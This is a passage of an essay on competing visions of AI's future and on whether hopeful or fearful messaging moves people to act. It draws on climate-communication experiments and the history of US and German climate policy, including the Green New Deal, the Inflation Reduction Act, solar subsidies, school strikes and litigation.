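Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts on what future each describes, who gains and loses, what part science plays and how much choice people have. The first came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development. It wants governments to create a global off switch. The second was a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes that technology can solve every material problem. He wants entrepreneurs to build freely, and treats regulators as an obstacle. The third came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised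 communities. It wants communities to help design research, get paid for taking part and have the right to refuse harmful systems. MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR disagree about who should hold power as much as about what AI will do.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their preferred remedy. That seems unfair to MIRI and DAIR, since warning people what will happen unless they act is a call to action, which is hardly fatalism. The study is more useful for showing that even DAIR, which is deeply suspicious of the industry's promises, says it dares "to imagine better futures". The study covers only one text from each camp, so it can't show how influential these visions are, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

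In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that campaigns against the concentration of power in the industry, accused companies of using the promise of artificial general intelligence to deflect scrutiny of the power they already hold. Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Acemoglu and Johnson hold a similar view. The Hamilton Project reported that the panel at a 2026 event discussed the strong influence of the vision of artificial general intelligence on the AI community as one reason firms neglect tools that would help workers.

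A vision can also start as a challenge to the status quo and later be used to defend it. Kashima and Fernando's *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* draws on the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who used "ideology" for a worldview that preserves the existing order and "utopia" for one that seeks to change it. When the Mont Pèlerin Society, a group of free-market thinkers, promoted its programme in the 1950s and 1960s, it was far from the economic orthodoxy of the day. By the time Kashima and Fernando were writing, critics could describe that programme as the ideology of the status quo. Once a vision gains power, the people who benefit from it have reason to defend it against newer ones.

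### What the power is for

The best reply to the critics is that anyone who demands accountability already has some idea of what power should be used for. A regulator who can switch off a hospital's diagnostic software has to judge when the software is bad enough to switch off. A union that wins a say over automation has to decide whether to ask for shorter hours, higher pay, retraining or a ban. Neither can use its power well without some view of good care or good work.

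Critics of the industry's visions tend to accept this in practice. In *Beyond AI Futurism*, Schwope and Schröder (2025) complain that technology companies use an imagined future to justify monopolies and deregulation. But they propose a new narrative, in which AI is a public tool, as well as enforcement of antitrust law. They also want governments to tie funding to social and ecological goals. They cite a British analysis which found that only about one AI company in seven focuses on solving a specific problem, while about one in five receives public money. AI Now, too, calls for worker organising and stricter rules, and then for a positive agenda of innovation that serves the public without putting AI at its centre.

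However, the reply applies better to people who want to redirect a technology than to those who only want to restrain its owners. People need a standard of harm to demand that a company pay for the harm it does, but they don't need a picture of a good society. They can also demand a say now and decide later how to use it, just as people won the vote before they agreed on what to vote for.

It also exposes a weakness in the forum objection. The revolutionary regimes that supposedly forced industrial society into balance had plenty of power, but their citizens could rarely hold them to account. Taking power from owners doesn't guarantee that the new holders will use it better, so a movement needs to say what it wants power for and who will be able to check it.

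### Where the two views part

Both sides can agree that the best case is a good vision with organised people behind it. They disagree about whether an attractive vision of the future makes people act. Advocates think many people don't act because nobody has shown them anything worth working for. Critics can point to Tarbell's readers, who learned about a wrong and wanted it stopped.

They also disagree about whether people who act can win without leverage, meaning some way to penalise refusal, such as a strike, a lawsuit or a lost election. If a vision brought in members but owners ignored it for years and gave way only when refusing became expensive, the vision would deserve less credit for the victory. Historical cases can help answer this question if they include campaigns that failed.

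The hardest disagreement to settle is about whose vision prevails. Advocates who ask scientists and writers for more hopeful futures often seem to assume that the best ones will spread on their merits. Acemoglu and Johnson expect people with money, status and past success to be heard first, as Lesseps was in Paris. If so, hopeful visions of AI may help the owners of AI more than anyone else unless citizens also have the means to press for a different future.

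## What experiments show about hope, fear and imagined futures

Some campaigners think alarm works better than any vision. In 2019 the climate activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum, "I don't want you to be hopeful. I want you to panic." She wanted her listeners to feel the fear she felt every day, and then to act.

A common argument for alarming messages starts from loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. Many people refuse a coin toss that would win them $110 or cost them $100. If losses weigh more than gains, a warning that people will lose clean air should move them more than a promise of cleaner air.

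But this argument is only about how much people care, and in the invented town a selfish resident would have skipped the meeting even if the housing rule had been worth twice as much. A campaigner can also appeal to loss aversion without spreading dread, by asking people to protect something good they already have.

Direct evidence on loss messages is limited. Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined the results of 46 studies of hope and climate action. Researchers had compared three of the hopeful messages, which said the environment could stay as it was if people acted, with messages about what people would lose if nobody did. The loss messages did slightly better, by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), though this difference could be due to chance. Without a neutral message for comparison, the result doesn't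 show whether the losses motivated people or the prospect of no change discouraged them.

### Imagining an ideal society

Psychologists use "utopian thinking" to mean imagining an ideal or best possible society, whether or not anyone could reach it. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies of what such thinking does. In the first, people more prone to utopian thinking scored higher on all three of Levitas's functions: change, criticism and compensation. That was only a correlation, but in the second study, prompting people to think about an ideal society made them more inclined to criticise their own society and try to change it.

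The third study looked at mental contrasting, which means picturing the ideal and then comparing the present with it. For example, someone might imagine a hospital where every patient can talk with the doctor, then remember their last visit, when a ten-year-old had to interpret for her mother. Fernando and colleagues found evidence that utopian thinking motivates people through this comparison.

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen found that pleasant fantasies alone can reduce people's effort, perhaps because they enjoy the success in advance and relax. She worked mostly on personal goals such as finding a job, so the finding may not carry over fully to politics. If it does, a speech that describes only a better future will motivate listeners less than one that also describes their present conditions.

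Later results were weaker. Lizzio‐Wilson, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *What could be?*, re-examined four experiments with 1,078 North Americans on economic inequality, climate change and gun laws. Asking some participants to imagine a future in which the issue was resolved had few significant effects. The researchers then pooled the 509 people who had done this and sorted them by how they rated the futures they had imagined.

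Only the subgroup that imagined a fairer and possible future had both low satisfaction with the current system and a greater willingness to act. The rest described ominous or neutral futures, though they had been asked for a good one, and used more hopeless language. This suggests that people asked for a positive vision often don't produce one. People who already wanted to act may find a good future easier to imagine, so the better visions may not have caused the willingness to act.

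Lizzio‐Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which utopian thinking left supporters of climate justice less exhausted but no more willing to take part in collective action. That looks like compensation, although people who are less exhausted might also keep campaigning for longer.

### A green city and a city of robots

In the 2018 studies, people imagined their own ideal societies, which they presumably liked, but a campaigner has to offer people a vision that someone else devised. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues tested two such visions in *Greens or space invaders*. One text described a city with clean energy, protected habitats and just enough for everyone, so nobody was poor. The other described a city of immense energy sources, robots and appliances, where everyone was wealthy and could satisfy almost any desire. A control group wrote about an ordinary day.

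In the first study, with 124 people, neither city raised readers' average wish to change society above the control group's. But the more readers liked the green city, the more they wanted social change, and the more likely they were to give part of a $1 bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. Liking the high-technology city made no such difference.

Each group had only about 40 people, too few to detect a modest average effect. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to like a city. Someone who loves the green city may have been an environmentalist, and a likely donor, before reading about it.

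The second study, with 288 people, gave clearer results. Readers of the green text were more willing than both other groups to do things like sign an environmental petition or give money to an environmental group. They were also more likely to believe that ordinary people could help bring the society about. The researchers treat this as a form of participative efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution to a shared effort makes a difference. This belief statistically accounted for part of the gap between the two cities in how strongly readers wanted to protect the environment.

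The comparison was somewhat biased against the high-technology city, though, because the second study mainly measured environmental action. There is no obvious reason why a text about household appliances should make anyone sign a petition about pollution. A fairer test would also have asked about actions that suit the high-technology city, such as lobbying for public research money.

Even so, the explanation is plausible. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people expect technology to advance anyway and think only scientists and engineers could do much to help.

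### How hope and fear can cancel out

Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, compared hope and fear. They recruited Americans online and, in the first study at least, excluded anyone who did not believe that humans contribute to climate change. Some participants imagined a future in which society had dealt with climate change, and others imagined one in which it had not. They chose three of ten pictures to match the future they imagined, then wrote about that future for at least three minutes. Everyone rated their hope, fear and intentions to act on seven-point scales. The actions ranged from using less energy at home to joining disruptive protests.

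In the first study, with 413 people, imagining the good future raised people's intentions. Those who imagined it scored 4.01, against 3.63 for a control group that went straight to the questions. Those who imagined the bad future scored 3.80, which was not reliably higher than the control group's score.

The second study, with 444 people, added a group who thought about the present state of the Earth's climate. The average scores were:

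| What people did | Hope | Fear | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a good future | 3.74 | 3.39 | 3.62 |
| Imagined a bad future | 2.79 | 4.40 | 3.96 |
| Thought about the present | 2.85 | 4.22 | 3.93 |
| Went straight to the questions | 3.18 | 3.43 | 3.35 |

Daysh and colleagues put the total effect of the good future at 0.19 in the first study and -0.02 in the second. These figures compare the good-future group with the average of all three groups (good future, bad future and a no-task control), rather than with the control group alone. In the first study, the difference from the control group was twice as large, at 0.38.

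The second study's figure is close to zero because imagining the good future raised hope but lowered fear, and both emotions went with a stronger intention to act. Compared with the three-group average, people who imagined the good future had about 0.50 points more hope and 0.35 points less fear. The published results imply that each extra point of hope went with about 0.22 points more intention to act, and each extra point of fear with about 0.35. The extra hope therefore corresponds to about 0.11 points more intention (0.50 × 0.22), and the reduced fear to about 0.12 points less (0.35 × 0.35).

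The result also depends on the comparison group. People who imagined the good future were about as afraid as those who skipped the task (3.39 against 3.43), and their intentions were slightly higher. Compared with people who thought about the present, they were much less afraid and their intentions were lower. Imagining the good future therefore seems to have prevented the worry that a few minutes' thought about the climate usually brings, rather than reduced worry that people already had.

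This gives some support to Thunberg's view, since people who imagined the bad future intended to do more than people who did not do the task. But people who thought about the present intended to do about as much (3.93 against 3.96). Thinking about the problem may have been enough to raise intentions, and imagining catastrophe may have added little.

Hope and fear were both associated with stronger intentions to act, and the link was stronger for fear in both studies. The researchers randomly assigned the tasks but not the emotions, so people who cared more about the climate may have been both more afraid and keener to act. Intending to join a protest is also much easier than joining one, as the German climate strike showed.

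### Readers who argue back

In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) had people read about a future instead of inventing one. In October 2022 they randomly assigned 382 Americans to read one of four short blog posts. "Our Dark Climate Future" described 2040 after people had failed to act together, with worse heat, floods and disease. "Our Bright Climate Future" described a 2040 in which burning fossil fuels could be illegal, animals and rivers had legal protection, and farming restored the land. The third post combined these two, and the fourth was about washing hands.

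No post had a statistically significant effect on what people intended to do for the climate, though the dark one came closest. Average intentions on a seven-point scale were 4.20 after the dark post, 3.78 after the bright one, 3.68 after both and 3.65 after the handwashing post.

The bright post also did little to help people imagine a sustainable world. When asked how easily they could imagine one, its readers scored 4.24, while people who had read about soap scored 4.19. Advocates of a positive vision hope that describing a good future will make it easier to imagine, but 245 words evidently weren't enough. Troy and colleagues suggest that stories or immersive video might work better.

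Some readers instead argued with the bright post, looking for flaws and thinking of objections. This was more common than in the handwashing group, and it went with weaker intentions among people with low or average collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can achieve its aim. The drop was small, about 0.16 of a point among those with low collective efficacy. People who already believed that society could act did not argue more, and the bright post made them more hopeful.

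People have little reason to argue with advice on handwashing, so a climate post would probably provoke more arguing whatever its tone. The dark post didn't provoke significantly less arguing than the bright one. It is also unclear what people were objecting to, since a reader may disbelieve a ban on fossil fuels or dislike it, and a campaigner would need a different answer in each case.

Putting both futures in one post didn't combine their advantages. The combined post left readers about as frightened as the dark post did, and no more hopeful than the handwashing group. It described the dark future first, which may have affected how readers responded to the rest. Oettingen's work suggests the opposite order, from the ideal to the present, but the experiment did not test that.

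### Hopeful people and hopeful messages

In the studies that Geiger and colleagues combined, people who felt more hope did, or were willing to do, somewhat more for the climate. The correlation was 0.18, so differences in hope accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in engagement.

Engagement was linked much more to what people were hopeful about than to how hopeful they were. Hope about actions they could take themselves or with others correlated with engagement at 0.40. Hope that climate change was no great problem, or would solve itself, correlated with it at -0.40.

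When researchers tried to make people more hopeful, engagement rose by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the hopeful group would be more engaged than one from the control group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message did nothing. The most common kind of message, which said that society could solve the problem, had no significant effect.

One possible reason the experiments found a much weaker link between hope and action than the surveys did is that hope doesn't cause much of the action it accompanies. Taking part in a campaign may make people hopeful, or something else, such as having politically active friends, may produce both the hope and the action.

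The other explanation is that the messages were weak, raising hope by only about 0.31 standard deviations. Geiger and colleagues calculated that if hope affected engagement as strongly as the surveys suggest, a rise that small would increase engagement by about 0.06, close to the 0.08 they found. On this reading, the experiments don't contradict the surveys.

But once the researchers set aside one extreme result, the messages that raised hope most were not the ones that raised engagement most. I take this as a reason to doubt that the messages raise engagement mainly by making people hopeful, though comparing messages from different studies is a rough test.

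Two kinds of experiment looked more promising, though each result rests on only two tests. Messages about what the reader could personally do raised engagement by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Long activities such as training programmes or computer simulations raised it by 0.49. Only three of the 24 experiments measured engagement at a later time, so the research as a whole gives little evidence about lasting action.

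### Seventeen messages compared

Small experiments that use different messages and measures are hard to compare. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages at once on 31,324 people in the United States. A control group watched a video about tying knots. Everyone could then take real actions, such as donating money or writing a letter to their representative, which the researchers would deliver, and make promises, such as committing to a march.

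The most consistently effective message said that collective action works and feels good. It told people that climate campaigns such as the Sunrise Movement had helped to win new policies, explained what letters, donations and marches can achieve, and asked people to remember or imagine making friends through climate action. In the supplement of the same title, Goldwert and Vlasceanu give the results for every message. The table shows how far some of the messages raised each kind of action above the control group's level, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks a result that was not distinguishable from zero in the main analysis.

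| Message | Raising public awareness | Political action | Financial action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action works and feels good | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| America's natural wonders are pure and sacred, and at risk | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| More and more Americans are angry about inaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| The threat is grave and unjust, but people can prevent it | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| A letter to a child who will be 30 in 2055 | 3 | 1* | 6 |
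| Climate action also brings jobs, health and cheap energy | 2* | 1* | 1* |
| Americans share the guilt for past emissions | 2* | 0* | 2* |

Each score averages several actions and promises, so a gain of 10 points doesn't mean that ten more people in every hundred took action. Letters to representatives are a more concrete measure. By my calculation from the published odds, about 38 percent of those who saw the winning message wrote in favour of climate action, compared with about 34 percent of the control group.

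Messages that used fear and anger did reasonably well. The threat message also told people that they could prevent the harm, so its result doesn't support using panic alone. The message about natural wonders came second. It fits the gentler use of loss aversion, since it described something people loved and then said they might lose it. In an earlier global study that Goldwert and colleagues cite, negative emotion was the most effective at getting people to share climate information on social media, but no message got them to do more of an effortful tree-planting task.

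The message about jobs, health and cheap energy failed, which is a problem for advocates of a positive vision. Participants saw a feed of social media posts about these benefits, then were asked which they had experienced or could most easily imagine. The closest equivalent in the AI debate is Schneier and Sanders's list of good uses. However, none of the 17 messages described a good future society in any detail.

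The letter came closest. Participants thought of a young child they knew, imagined that child as an adult in 2055, and wrote to that future adult about what they themselves had done to keep the planet liveable. In the main analysis, the exercise increased donations and other financial action but had no clear effect on political action. Participants who wrote the letter were less likely than the control group to write to their representative in favour of climate action, perhaps because they had just written one letter and did not want to write another.

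The letter did better in a second analysis, which included only people who gave details such as age and party, and adjusted for those details. Its gains were 6, 3 and 6 points, close to the winning message's 7, 3 and 6. But only 1,002 of the 1,733 people assigned to the letter finished the whole survey, compared with 1,266 of 1,742 for the winning message. Those in the letter group who finished may have been unusually committed, so the letter's effect is uncertain. In the same analysis, the anger message's gain in political action fell to one point, which could be due to chance.

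Follow-up work by Goldwert and colleagues suggests that the winning message succeeded mostly by strengthening people's belief that action works, though the good feelings helped too. The message also told people that 80 percent of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action. This need not contradict the German experiment in which expecting a bigger march made people less likely to go, because hearing that most people share a belief is different from hearing that they will turn up and do the work.

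Engagement with an action was about 9 points lower when it came eighth in the survey instead of first, probably because people were tired. That difference was nearly as large as the effect of the best message. When the researchers contacted everyone again two weeks later, they found no differences between the groups, but only a quarter of people replied, too few to show whether the effects had faded.

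### From climate to AI

None of these experiments tested a message about AI, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

The finding about participative efficacy seems the most likely to apply to AI, because it concerns what readers can do in a future rather than the climate itself. The high-technology city that left its readers unmoved looks a lot like the abundance that AI companies promise, where most readers would also have little to do. A vision of hospital interpreting that patients, nurses and deaf people's organisations could campaign for would give them a part in that future.

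Doubt that action can work probably matters for AI too. The optimistic climate post put off the people who doubted that society could act, and many people may doubt that anyone can make a large AI company change course. They might need to hear about a successful campaign before they hear about the world that campaigning could build. Climate campaigners can point to the Sunrise Movement, but AI campaigners would need true examples of their own.

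The climate findings on hope are harder to apply to AI. Solar power replaces the fuels that cause the harm, whereas the same AI companies, and often the same models, produce both the benefits and the harms. A glowing account of AI in medicine might therefore persuade readers that the technology is being managed well and that rules would only slow it down. That would resemble the hope that climate change will solve itself, which was associated with less action. An experiment on AI would have to measure support for rules separately from enthusiasm for the technology.

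Fear may also work differently for AI than for climate change. Daysh and colleagues' participants found the present state of the climate alarming as soon as they thought about it, but someone who thinks about AI today may remember a chatbot that helped with a tax form. The students in Budapest thought the films exaggerated, so people might resist a frightening message about AI in the way they resisted the bright climate post. Warnings about lost jobs or automated decisions would be easier to believe.

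Politics could also make the results for AI different from those for climate. Most of the 17 climate messages had little effect on Republicans, and AI may not divide Americans along the same political lines.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could randomly assign people in one city to read about a hospital with good interpreting, a hospital where the software had harmed patients, a campaign that had won better rules, or some combination of these. They could then invite all the participants to a public meeting a month later and count how many from each group came.

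## What moved climate policy

Experiments that compare a message with a video about knots don't test whether a climate law can get past oil companies, a divided legislature and the next election. The comparison that Schneier and Sanders drew in one sentence therefore needs to be tested against events as well as messages.

### The dream and the nightmare

In 2004, the American political strategists Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus called for a positive climate vision in *The Death of Environmentalism*, which drew on interviews with more than 25 leaders and funders of the environmental movement. Nearly all of them thought that stopping climate change meant remaking the world economy, yet in public they asked for pollution controls and cars that used less petrol. Shellenberger and Nordhaus wrote that Martin Luther King had inspired people with a dream, while environmentalists were in effect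 giving an "I have a nightmare" speech that left possible supporters feeling helpless. They wanted a programme of investment in clean energy instead. Shellenberger had already helped to found a coalition for one, which promised three million jobs.

In *There Is Something Different About Global Warming*, Carl Pope (2004), who then ran the Sierra Club, agreed that the movement lacked an inspiring vision for the climate. But he pointed out that the same movement, with the same habits, had roused the public over mercury and wilderness. He thought global warming was a different problem because it was distant and hard to picture, whereas people in Cleveland could see their river burn. He also expected more resistance. A clean economy might benefit the country, and even General Motors, but not Exxon, and the companies that profited from carbon did not want to pay for the change.

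Gus Speth, dean of Yale's forestry school, objected to the comparison with King. In a 2006 radio interview quoted in Grist's *Connecting the dots, part I*, he said that King's followers "were living a nightmare" and needed a vision, while the Americans who ought to act on the climate were living in a dream and needed to wake up. If he was right, the best message depends on what the audience already knows. For example, clients who have replaced a translator with software might need a warning about AI, but the translator doesn't.

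King's speech is also poor evidence for offering a dream alone. According to *‘Break Through’ The Book*, the Breakthrough Institute's web page for Shellenberger and Nordhaus's later book, King began with injustice and urgency and turned to the dream after the singer Mahalia Jackson called out to him. Shellenberger and Nordhaus conceded in the book that the dream would have been much less powerful without the nightmare before it, in a passage quoted in The Zephyr's *The Mob Rules* (2008).

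People were already protesting by then. Gary Younge's *The Speech* cites Justice Department figures of 758 demonstrations and 14,733 arrests in ten weeks of that summer. The speech can't have caused protests that came before it, but King had used versions of the dream passage earlier, and those may have helped keep the movement going.

Shellenberger and Nordhaus later came to criticise part of their remedy. In a 2011 speech, *The Long Death of Environmentalism*, they complained that "fantasies about green jobs" were promises the climate bill of the day could not fulfil.

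### From a sit-in to a law

Other campaigners revived the promise of green jobs on a larger scale. In November 2018 the Sunrise Movement, which young activists had founded in 2017, occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, to call for a Green New Deal. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a seat in the House, joined the protest.

In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez and more than 60 colleagues set out what this meant in *H. Res. 109*, a resolution in the U.S. House of Representatives. It proposed a ten-year national effort to get all the country's electricity from clean sources, upgrade every building, build high-speed rail and create millions of well-paid jobs. This was a positive vision, although the resolution opened with dying coral reefs and deadly heat. Passing it would not have made the proposals law or provided any money for them.

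Green New Deal policies were popular before most people knew the name. In a December 2018 poll, 82 percent of respondents had never heard of a "Green New Deal", but 64 percent of Republican voters supported the policies, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*. McConnell, a researcher who summarised the same polling, puts support among all registered voters at 81 percent.

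Four months later, support for the Green New Deal among Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week had dropped from 54 to 22 percent. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson et al., 2019) linked the decline to conservative media and to growing familiarity with the policy. Regular Fox viewers may have differed from other Republicans in other ways, so the channel may not explain the whole decline. But the vision's opponents clearly had a large audience. When Senate Republicans forced a vote on the resolution in March 2019, 57 senators voted against it, 43 Democrats voted "present", and nobody voted for it.

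The Green New Deal did better inside the Democratic Party. Meunier notes in *How youth-led climate movements played a role* that candidates hardly mentioned climate policy in the 2016 primaries, but 16 of the 26 Democrats who ran for president in 2020 endorsed the Green New Deal. Joe Biden published a less ambitious plan. Sunrise had given politicians an electoral reason to pay attention, in addition to the appeal of proposals such as high-speed rail. It backed challengers against sitting Democrats, and its volunteers made thousands of calls to help Senator Ed Markey, who had co-sponsored the resolution, survive a primary he had looked likely to lose.

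Biden's climate programme then had to pass a Senate split 50–50. An early version would have paid electricity companies that added clean power quickly and charged those that did not. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, opposed this, and his colleagues dropped it because they needed his vote. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, committed $369 billion to clean energy and the climate, much of it as tax credits. It had few penalties, and the main one was a fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations. It also required the government to offer land for drilling before issuing new wind and solar permits on federal land.

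The Sunrise Movement (2022) called the drilling provisions "unacceptable". Marcela Mulholland had joined the sit-in in Pelosi's office and written that activists would not settle, but she recalled in *A High-Stakes Dance with Social Movements* that by 2022 "settling felt like a miracle."

Meunier argues that the law would probably have failed without young activists. Jasny, Jayko and Fisher (2024), in *Same old story with a different ending*, argue instead that it passed because it subsidised clean energy without punishing fossil-fuel companies. Their surveys in 2010, 2016, 2017 and 2022 of the people and organisations most involved in US climate policy showed that positions had barely changed.

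These accounts may both be right. Jasny and colleagues asked what people thought about policies, not how urgently they wanted them, so Sunrise could have made climate a higher priority for Democrats without changing anyone's answers. Many of the respondents were also different people from one wave to the next. Since the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate, anything that supplied one vote was necessary, including the concessions to Manchin and two narrow wins in Georgia. The close vote therefore doesn't show who deserves most of the credit.

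### What survived the cuts

Biden's officials hoped that places with new factories and wind farms would defend the law. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) tested this in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, using surveys of 5,026 Americans in 2024. They compared people living near new projects with people in the same state who lived farther away. The closest fifth were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to say they had noticed a project, but no more likely to hold Biden responsible for it. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 7 points.

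Part of the reason may be that the money went through private companies, which usually thanked governors and local officials. Governors also spoke up more often than the White House. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that 49 percent of people surveyed thought their governor had played a large part in bringing clean energy to their state, while 41 percent said the same of Biden. Sixty-six percent, including half of Republicans, thought clean energy projects were good for the economy, but few voters connected the projects with a law they might lose.

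On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed a law that phased out the subsidies for wind, solar and electric cars and delayed the methane fee until 2034. In March, 21 House Republicans had signed a letter defending the energy credits, but only two House Republicans voted against the final bill. Gazmararian and colleagues think Republicans might have faced more pressure if voters had known where the local benefits came from. They also say that party loyalty and other forces contributed to the repeal, so better publicity might not have saved the credits.

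The law did have some organised defenders. Rhodium Group's *Senate Reconciliation Bill Keeps Cuts to Clean Energy* reports that senators removed a proposed tax on wind and solar farms before the bill passed on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) reports that nuclear and geothermal companies kept many of their incentives. Gazmararian and colleagues suspect that businesses are more likely than voters to protect such subsidies, because a company knows exactly which credit it could lose.

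The damage so far is serious but partial. Electric cars made up 5.9 percent of new US car sales in the second quarter of 2026, about two percentage points less than a year earlier, according to Axios' *Clean energy hurt but resilient one year after GOP budget law* (2026). The research firm BloombergNEF now expects 42 percent less new wind capacity by 2035 than it did before the cuts. Companies have also cancelled factories worth billions of dollars. C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025) cites a projection that the cuts will raise US emissions in 2035 by about 7 percent.

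However, MIT researchers estimated in 2026 that 67 to 74 percent of the original law's expected clean energy growth and emissions cuts would survive, ESG Dive reports, even though the programme had lost much of its legal protection within three years. One reason is rising demand for electricity, some of it from technology companies. Another is probably the low price of solar power.

### How solar power became cheap

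The average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, from about 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour to 4.4 cents, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency.

Governments paid for much of the early research on solar power and then created a market for it. Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power at a fixed price for 20 years. The first price was about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, and electricity customers covered the cost. The guarantee let households and farmers borrow to install panels, and manufacturers, increasingly in China, built bigger factories to supply them. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT estimated in 2018 that the cost of panels fell by about 97 percent between 1980 and 2012, and that policies to expand the market accounted for around 60 percent of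 the drop.

Advocates of a positive vision can cite some of this history as support. Hermann Scheer, a member of the German parliament who helped to write the law, had published books about an economy that would run on sunlight. But fear also helped, because the Chernobyl disaster had turned many Germans against nuclear power. Critics can point to the guarantee, which gave panel owners a legal right to be paid a set price for their power. When later governments cut the price for power from new panels, existing owners kept the price they had signed up for.

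Owning solar panels doesn't seem to have made people more political. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes* used surveys that followed households in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom over several years, and found no change in residents' interest in politics, party identification or trust in government. The German policy cut costs without first building a political movement among the people who benefited from it.

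Cheap solar may also have contributed more to the Green New Deal's vision than the reverse. Most of the fall in solar's price came before 2018, and it made a country powered by clean electricity sound much less fanciful.

### The school strikes

Greta Thunberg was 15 when she began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. That October the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, published a report, which the press summed up as a warning that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. Within a year the strikes had spread across the world and grown into the huge marches of September 2019. In a survey by the sociologist Dana Fisher, which Meunier cites, half the participants were under 23 and a quarter were under 18.

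The school strikes are evidence against the view that people will act together only for a future they find attractive. Thunberg demanded that governments listen to the scientists, but she didn't describe the society that would result. American organisers also asked for a Green New Deal, so some marchers had a programme as well as a warning. But the warning came first, and it drew crowds in countries where few people had heard of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsored the Green New Deal in Congress.

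The strikes' effect on policy is harder to judge. On the day of the big September march, the German government agreed on a climate package with a carbon price starting at 10 euros a tonne, which the strikers thought was far too low. A few months later, the government raised the starting price to 25 euros. Ministers had already been working on the package for months before the march, so the strikes can't have been its only cause.

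The evidence on votes is better. Marc Fabel and colleagues (2022) used mobile-phone data to estimate how many people from each part of Germany had joined the strikes, and found that the Greens gained more support where more people had taken part. Many strikers were too young to vote, though their parents could. This suggests that alarm can give a movement some influence over elections, even when the marchers cannot punish a government themselves.

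### Climate change in court

Some of the strikers, including Luisa Neubauer, one of Germany's best-known strike organisers, also challenged the country's 2019 climate law in court. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled in their favour because the law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030, which threatened the freedom of people who would still be alive then. Within months the government raised its 2030 target from a 55 percent cut in emissions to 65 percent, compared with 1990, and moved its climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045. The strikes and the growing Green vote added to the pressure for stronger targets, but only the court could oblige parliament to rewrite the law.

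Courts have had less success in making oil companies pay. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared projections that ExxonMobil's scientists had recorded or produced between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed, and judged 63 to 83 percent of them accurate. On average, the scientists had expected warming of about 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade, close to what happened. Meanwhile, the company's executives and advertisements stressed how uncertain climate science was.

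That record shows what the company knew, but that knowledge alone doesn't make it accountable. In 2019, New York State had already lost a case accusing ExxonMobil of misleading investors about the costs of climate rules. A Dutch court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024.

The most authoritative ruling was an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on 23 July 2025. Law students in the Pacific islands proposed asking the court in 2019, and the government of Vanuatu took the idea to the United Nations. The judges said unanimously that states have a legal duty to protect the climate, which includes regulating companies. A state that fails in this duty, for example by subsidising or licensing fossil fuels, may have to stop and compensate those it has harmed. The opinion is not binding, and it didn't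 reverse any of the cuts to clean energy that Trump had signed 19 days earlier.

Litigation is the critics' best example from climate politics, though a mixed one. It worked in Germany because politicians obey the Constitutional Court. Where nobody can enforce a ruling, campaigners still have to persuade voters, so the case for a positive vision still applies.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

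Like those of climate change, the harms of AI are spread across many people. AI-generated junk online wastes a little of each reader's time, while a handful of companies have billions at stake and can pay lobbyists to protect their interests. Pope's remark about Exxon applies here, since rules that would benefit the public may leave the largest AI companies worse off, no matter how attractive the resulting future is.

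But some of AI's harms resemble local pollution more than climate change. A worker who loses a job to software, or a family beside a noisy data centre, can name the harm and often the company responsible. If Pope was right about why campaigns against local pollution did better, people may organise against these harms without anyone describing a better future to them.

The falling price of solar panels is the most encouraging part of the climate record, but it is also where the comparison with AI is weakest. As panels get cheaper, they replace coal plants, whose owners lose customers even if nobody defeats them in parliament. When AI gets cheaper, its harmful uses get cheaper too. A hospital that starts using AI for interpreting doesn't reduce anyone's use of AI for fraud or surveillance, and its fees may help its supplier build more powerful models.

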